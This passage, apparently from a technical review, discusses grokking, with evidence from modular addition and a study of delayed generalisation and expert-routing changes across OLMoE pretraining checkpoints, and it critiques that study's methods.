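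The measure could have missed gradual progress during the plateau, because it tests for only one feature, chosen from the finished network. A network might first learn parts of the energy calculation that do not yet correlate with the total. Still, the results from modular addition do not establish that every plateau hides gradual progress.

### Tests in language models

This change is harder to measure in language models, because their training data follow no single rule and their possible inputs can't all be tested. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with about seven billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from training. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them.

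Li and colleagues examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Texts reached a low loss at different times, and benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after many had done so. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because each group of data has its own delay.

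This use of "grokking" is looser than in the arithmetic experiments. OLMoE is trained on most of its data about once, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it can have a low loss on a text before training on it. In that case, the low loss reflects what the model learned from other texts, which is itself a kind of generalisation.

The sharp jumps in their plots also come partly from how they form the groups. They group benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answers them correctly, and pair each group with training texts of similar content. Because all the questions in a group become reliably correct at the same checkpoint, the group's curve must jump there. The delay between the two curves in a pair would mean more if it were longer than in pairs matched at random.

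Li and colleagues follow the change inside the model by recording which experts each text passes through. They measure the edit distance between two texts' routes, which is the number of changes needed to turn one route into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 7, 2 and 5 in successive layers and another uses 3, 7, 4 and 5, the distance is one. They also measure how similar a text's experts are from one layer to the next. After the loss had levelled off, routes became more alike across texts and more consistent across layers.

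Both measures are based on activations, because they record how the model processes particular inputs. The second also uses a vector that represents each expert, but neither tracks the weights as a whole. Researchers can compute both from training texts, without benchmarks or a test set.

Li and colleagues report strong correlations between these measures and benchmark scores. However, with ten checkpoints from one training run, almost anything that changes steadily, including the number of training steps, would correlate with improving scores. A more convincing test would compare models that generalise to different degrees at the same training step. A further test would alter the routes directly and check whether benchmark scores change.

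Models that keep memorising would be useful for the first kind of test. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer that continued to train on addition and subtraction without grokking. Its accuracy levelled off near 98% on problems like those in its training data, but stayed at 0% on a held-out case with the numbers 5 and 7. The paper reports only accuracy for this experiment, not measurements of the weights or activations. Xu lists language models with billions of weights among the cases where one weight-based measure, the commutator defect, remains untested.
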